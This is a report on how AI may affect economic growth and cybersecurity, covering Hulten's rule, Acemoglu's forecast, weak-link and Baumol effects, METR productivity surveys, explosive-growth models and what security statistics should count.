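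Defenders also find it harder to let AI act on its own. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely, citing the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that an attacker's problems are all technical. An attacker loses little when an AI agent crashes someone else's computer, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own network could lose its patient records, and someone has to take responsibility for that decision. Chismon thinks ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on, so he expects attackers to benefit more in the short term. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* reaches the same conclusion about the near term, but describes strong potential for better defences later.

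### What a safety policy should count

The right figures to collect depend on which of these arguments is correct.

| Main danger | What to count | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More people copying known attacks | Attackers, attempts, the share that succeed and total losses | Malware samples |
| A few people making new attacks | Break-ins through flaws the software maker did not know about, and the size of the largest losses | Total attacks |
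| Defenders falling behind | How long organisations take to install fixes | The number of fixes that companies issue |

If copying is the main danger, a tool's price and ease of use matter more than its maximum capability. A government would want to know how many people are trying for the first time, and the ages of people who own home-made guns are a partial indication. Restricting sellers, teaching cashiers to spot counterfeit notes and fixing old software flaws would all help. A falling success rate would be a good sign even if the number of attempts rose.

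If the danger is new kinds of attack, it is a mistake to wait for counts, because new kinds are rare and the best ones may go unnoticed. Testing AI models before release is more useful, but only if skilled people carry out the tests, because a test with novices measures how well the model helps people copy existing attacks. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, argues that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. That warning is about what the models can do, and only days earlier the agency had described the actual attacks as familiar.

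Governments also have to keep publishing the figures. The change from kit guns to conversion devices is visible only because ATF listed the devices separately. In August 2024, ATF improved its system so that police could report 3D-printed guns more precisely. But according to its *Firearms Trace Data Reports*, a web page last updated in February 2026, the agency had not published national reports for 2024 or later.

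## What this means for growth forecasts

An economist who forecasts growth has to combine haircuts, steel, software and everything else into one total. That total depends on how much of each people buy, so every forecast of AI's effect on growth includes an assumption about the mix, whether or not the forecaster states it. Published forecasts range from about half a percent over a decade to 30% a year. Economists who start from similar equations reach such different forecasts partly because they disagree about how easily people can switch to whatever AI makes cheap.

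### Hulten's rule

When a productivity gain makes a task cheaper, total output rises by roughly the task's share of all costs multiplied by the proportional fall in its cost. The economist Charles Hulten worked this out in 1978.

Suppose customer service makes up 5% of businesses' costs, and a chatbot makes it 10% cheaper. The rule gives a gain of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The old mix of purchases, which used to cost 100, now costs 99.5, and people can spend the other 0.5 on a little more of everything. The calculation leaves out any switch towards products that need a lot of customer service.

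That omission does little harm when the saving is small. The table applies the formula from the restaurant kitchen to the same 5% share.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if customer service gets 10% cheaper | Gain if it gets 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mix can't change) | 0.50% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.52% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 0.53% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.56% | 45% |

For the 90% saving, Hulten's rule gives a gain of 4.5%. That is nearly right if the mix can't change, but it is only a tenth of the true gain if the elasticity of substitution is 2.

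Economists often use a logarithmic version of the rule, in which the gain is the share times the logarithm of the speedup. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that this version assumes people buy 1% more of a task whenever its price falls by 1%. The task's share of spending therefore stays fixed as it gets cheaper, whereas the simple rule holds quantities fixed.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), he used existing studies to estimate what fraction of tasks AI would affect and how much it would save on each. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and equipment used to produce it, by about 0.55% over ten years. Hulten's rule gives a gain of that size if, for example, tasks worth 4% of all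 costs become 14% cheaper. More productive companies also invest more, so the estimated gain in GDP is larger, at 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

The same rule gives very different forecasts depending on its inputs. In *AI Economics*, the blogger adhikars11 (2026) contrasts Acemoglu's 0.06 percentage points a year with an Anthropic estimate of 0.7 to 1.8. Researchers at Anthropic found that people regularly used Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, and estimated that it made those tasks five times as fast. The logarithmic rule gives a gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%, or roughly 1.7 points a year if the gain is spread over a decade.

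Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of tools that predate the coding agents of 2025, so his forecast partly reflects what economists knew in 2024. But Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu still expected about 0.55%.

Official statistics can't yet settle the question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that American output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of about 2% since 1947. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%. Output per hour therefore rose 0.9% in those three months, after growing at an annual rate of only 1.6% over the previous three quarters. The official release gave no cause for the faster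 growth.

A gain of 0.06 points a year would be too small to see in figures that vary this much. A gain of 1.8 points would mean productivity would have grown by only 0.3% without AI, which is possible but unusually low. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas pointed to a large upward revision of the official data, which he thinks reflects AI.

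### When spending moves to what did not get cheaper

In the table above, the gain is smallest when the mix can't change. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the whole economy is close to that case. If production needs every task, the worst-performing task limits the result. Michael Kremer modeled such "weak links" in 1993, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because a rubber seal failed.

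Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the extreme case in which machines do some tasks at no cost and without limit. If those tasks make up a share s of all costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

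The formula assumes that the people who used to do the automated work don't move to the remaining tasks. If all the freed workers and equipment moved, and were as good at the new work as the old, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The table shows both cases for σ = 0.3.

| Share of all costs that machines take over | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone and everything moves |
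|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| One third (about half of all paid work) | 1.19 times | 1.79 times |
| Two thirds | 1.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row for an AI that does all cognitive work, and get a gain of just under a fifth. The last column shows how much their result depends on what happens to the displaced workers. The true figure for cognitive work would lie between the two columns, because an accountant would need time and tools to become a good electrician. Most of the gain also comes late, since going from two thirds to 95% adds far more than going from nothing to two thirds.

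Spending moves in the same direction as the workers. The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to play as it did in the eighteenth century. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with other wages, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods, a pattern called the Baumol effect.

Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between the two. Factories become ten times as productive, care does not improve, and workers can move freely. Total output rises 2.1-fold, and goods' share of spending falls from 50% to 17%. A second tenfold improvement raises output by only another 23%, because goods are now a small share of spending. The logarithmic rule, applied with the original 50% share, would forecast a 3.2-fold rise for each improvement.

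People in this example buy more goods after the first improvement, about twice as many for each hour of care as before. The mix of units therefore moves towards goods, while spending, which growth forecasts depend on, moves towards care.

The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If firms could easily replace other inputs with computing, that share should have grown. Most estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital in general fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and the estimate for AI in software development is lower, at 0.25.

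But these estimates all describe past changes, and Cunningham's example of turning lead into gold suggests they may not hold after a hundredfold fall in price.

### New products and new tasks

Making existing products cheaper can produce only limited growth if people eventually have enough of them. Many economists therefore model long-run growth as an increase in the number of different products. Suppose an economy divides a fixed amount of resources equally among N products, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between them. The value of its output is then proportional to N^(1/(σ − 1)). If σ is 4, doubling the number of products makes people 26% better off, even though the total quantity stays the same.

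The same formula gives an absurd result for weak links. With σ at 0.3, doubling the number of tasks cuts output by 63%, because each new task is one more thing that production can't do without. Jones and Tonetti kept the number of tasks fixed because of this problem. In their model, new inventions are better ways of doing old tasks, such as ploughing with a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox. They also tried adding new products on top of the tasks, which made the model much more complicated but gave many of the same predictions.

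Their solution seems reasonable for farming but less so for the cases in this report. Making a product requires every step, so the steps are weak links, but customers can choose between products. Venture capitalists backing social networks and accountants answering what-if questions were adding something closer to new products. A model with a fixed list of tasks leaves out this kind of growth, which probably matters more over 50 years than over five.

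New tasks also affect wages. In the models that Acemoglu built with Pascual Restrepo, automation takes tasks from workers, who regain work when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In MIT's article, Acemoglu says he does not think anyone knows yet where the new tasks for people using generative AI will come from.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) give a partial answer in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*: new work depends on people who can spot something worth doing. In their model, a worker finds the next improvement with probability γ, carries it out for a net gain of M, and continues until she runs out of ideas, so the expected value of her work is γM/(1 − γ). If a tool doubles M from 1 to 2, a worker with a 50% chance of finding the next idea gains 1, and a worker with a 90% chance gains 9. Cheaper tools are therefore worth most to people who are best at finding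 ideas, and a shortage of such people could be a bottleneck. Agrawal and colleagues add that studies of which jobs AI will affect describe current ways of working, which people will change.

### What price statistics miss

To measure growth, statisticians have to separate rising prices from rising output, which is harder when the mix of purchases changes. They can price the old mix in both years or the new mix in both years, and the two methods give different answers. American GDP figures average the two. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) notes that its measures of AI speedup come from the same theory, and averaging works well on its example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests. Her gains are 1.33 on the old mix and 1.5 on the new, and their geometric mean is 1.41, which matches her true gain.

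Averaging fails for a new product because it has no earlier price. Suppose a family would pay up to $15 to have an old letter translated. A translator charges $40, but a new program does it for $1, so the family gains $14. If statisticians start tracking the program's price the following year, they will record any fall from $1 to 50 cents, but never the $14 gain. GDP rises by at most the $1 the family spends. Similarly, the small benefit that readers got from AI-written books would hardly appear in GDP, since much of it is value beyond what they paid.

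GDP growth forecasts could leave out a large part of AI's benefits if those benefits are mainly in health, so a modest forecast does not necessarily mean the benefits will be modest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Jones's argument, suggests that longer and healthier lives might matter more to people than any effect on total growth.

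### Time saved and value gained

Measuring hours saved has the opposite fault and usually overstates the value of new work. Suppose a ten-hour job is worth $300 to the person who wants it. At $100 an hour it would cost $1,000, so nobody does it. AI then cuts the job to one hour, and the buyer pays $100 for something worth $300. The gain is $200, but valuing the nine saved hours at $100 each would put it at $900.

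Cunningham and Whitfill show that the true gain lies between two simple estimates. Suppose the price of a job falls from $1,000 to $100 because it takes nine fewer hours, and the job is worth $1,200, $800, $600, $300 and $150 to five different people. Only the first would have bought it at the old price, so counting the saving on jobs that people already bought gives $900. Counting nine saved hours on all five jobs gives $4,500. The true gain is $2,350, which is the first person's $900 saving plus the difference between what the job is worth to each of the other four and the $100 they pay.

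METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had raised the value of their work, and it reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for speed was higher, at 3 times, according to ClawdBytes' summary of the survey, *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026). Even the figures for value may be too high. METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) reports that METR's own staff, who knew that people tend to exaggerate AI's help, gave the lowest answers of any group. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers had overestimated the effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

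Records of what people do with AI don't remove the bias. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. The study calls this a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people who finish a task ten times as fast probably don't produce ten times as much value.

Suppose a researcher finds that people now spend 10% of their time on tasks that AI has made five times as fast. Cunningham calculates the gain in output for different elasticities. The last column, calculated with the same formula, gives the time these tasks must have taken before the speedup.

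| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output | Share of time before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 36% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 2% |

In the kitchen example, cooks spent a tenth of their time chopping before the machine arrived, and a higher elasticity meant a larger gain. When the share of time is measured after the tool arrives, a higher elasticity means a smaller gain, because people who switch easily hardly did the task when it was slow. A researcher who knew the shares both before and after could work out the elasticity and then the gain.

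METR has a related objection to Anthropic's 17%. The estimate assumes that AI speeds up every task in a category as much as the ones people bring to Claude, so if those memos are written five times as fast, it counts all memo writing as five times as fast. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a month on memos, two of them on routine ones. AI lets her write the routine memos five times as fast, and she writes five times as many. Her chats would show a fivefold speedup and she would still spend ten hours a month on memos, but the memos she used to write would now take 8.4 hours instead of ten, so she would be only 1.2 times as fast.

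Experiments can instead underestimate the gains from AI. When METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, 30 to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore thinks its estimate was probably too low. Still, Cunningham and Whitfill note that workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. The bias from new work may help explain this gap, since growth would stay modest if much of the time saved were on jobs worth little.

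### From 2.5% growth to an explosion

The forecasts differ most in how many tasks machines take over and how easily people can do without the rest.

| Forecast | Growth | Assumption about the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.55% more productivity over ten years | AI makes a small, known set of tasks somewhat cheaper |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends continue | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines take over tasks at the historical pace, and the remaining tasks limit output |
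| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve as fast as computers | 6% a year by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 | Machines take over tasks much faster, but some still need people |
| Explosive growth | No upper limit in the model | Machines do every essential task |

The case for modest growth is that average American income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. In Jones and Tonetti's forecast from past trends, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth never accelerated.

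Jones and Tonetti's account of the past also shows how much growth depended on changing the mix of work. They calculate that if machines had improved since 1950 but taken over no new tasks, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. This estimate is uncertain, partly because they had ChatGPT estimate which tasks people had automated and when. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1.

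The argument for a large acceleration starts from a loop that Jones and Tonetti include in both of their forecasts. New ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and higher output pays for more research. Whether the loop speeds up without limit depends on a quantity they call Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here p is the yearly improvement in what people can do, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth rate of total output. Growth eventually settles down if Φ is below one and explodes if it is above one. With p at 0.5%, σ at 0.3 and g at 3%, Φ is about 1 if x is 1.7% and about 2 if x is 4%, a rate based on the computer industry. Raising σ to 0.5 while keeping x at 1.7% gives a Φ of 1.3. The long-run forecast therefore depends on a number that economists can't measure precisely.

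Explosive growth comes from removing people from production entirely. Today, a firm that keeps adding machines runs short of workers to use them, so each extra machine adds less. If machines do everything, that limit disappears. Suppose the economy's machines are worth 2.5 years of output, people invest 20% of output in new ones, and 5% wear out each year. The stock then grows by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines become twice as productive, the stock is worth 1.25 years of output and grows by 11% a year. If their productivity doubles again, it grows by 27%. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, but that bottlenecks may prevent this if either is only partly automated.

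*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a computer model that lets users try their own assumptions, follows a similar loop in more detail. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment. The model includes delays in building new capacity and limits such as energy. Users can also choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks or never work again, the two cases in the weak-link table.

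But GATE has a fixed list of tasks and only a simple picture of what people want to buy, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The direction of the error is unclear, because new tasks that need people would slow automation, while new products that people value would make growth worth more than the model indicates.

The strongest reply to the weak-link argument is that people will use AI to automate the weak links, because the reward for automating a bottleneck grows as it gets more expensive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti spread new ideas across all tasks, when companies would direct research at the most valuable ones. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment, to a model restrained mainly by the slow growth of human labour. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*,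 expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

Evidence from software partly supports this reply. Coding agents raised output by more than a model with fixed human effort allows, though releases still rose much less than code. Some bottlenecks are also harder to automate than reviewing a program. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night, and AI cannot create more land. If 5% of the economy cannot be automated, the gain from automating the rest is large but finite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at that 5%.

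Forecasters on both sides could test their views by tracking how income is divided among tasks. If AI is easing its own bottlenecks, the share of income going to hard-to-automate tasks should stop rising as firms automate them. If those weak links continue to limit growth, their share should keep rising while AI services get cheaper and take a small share of income, as computers have.

### Electric motors and the time it takes to change the mix

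Even if the optimists are right about the size of the gains, they may take decades to arrive. A nineteenth-century factory ran on one steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft with belts leading down to each machine. When owners bought an electric motor, they at first put it where the engine had been and kept the shaft. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, instead of crowding them round the shaft, and use cheaper single-storey buildings.

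In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Factory owners could buy electric motors quickly, but they were reluctant to abandon working factories, and engineers had to learn how to design new ones. Conversable Economist quotes a similar account from Jones, in which Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and city life.

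A forecaster who relies on early results can underestimate the effect of a new tool if what gets built changes slowly. Suppose every factory installs a new motor that raises output by 2% in an old building and by 20% in a redesigned one, and owners redesign 3% of the remaining old factories each year. After ten years, 26% of factories have been redesigned and the average gain is 6.7%. After 40 years, 70% have been redesigned and the average gain is 14.7%. An economist who studied only factories that had not yet been redesigned would estimate the gain at 2%.

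AI might spread faster than this, because a software company can reorganise its work without demolishing a building, and AI can help plan the change. Other organisations have more to change. A hospital could start using a scan-reading AI within weeks, but to turn the radiologists' saved hours into more treatment, it would also need surgeons and beds for the extra patients, and insurers willing to pay for their care.
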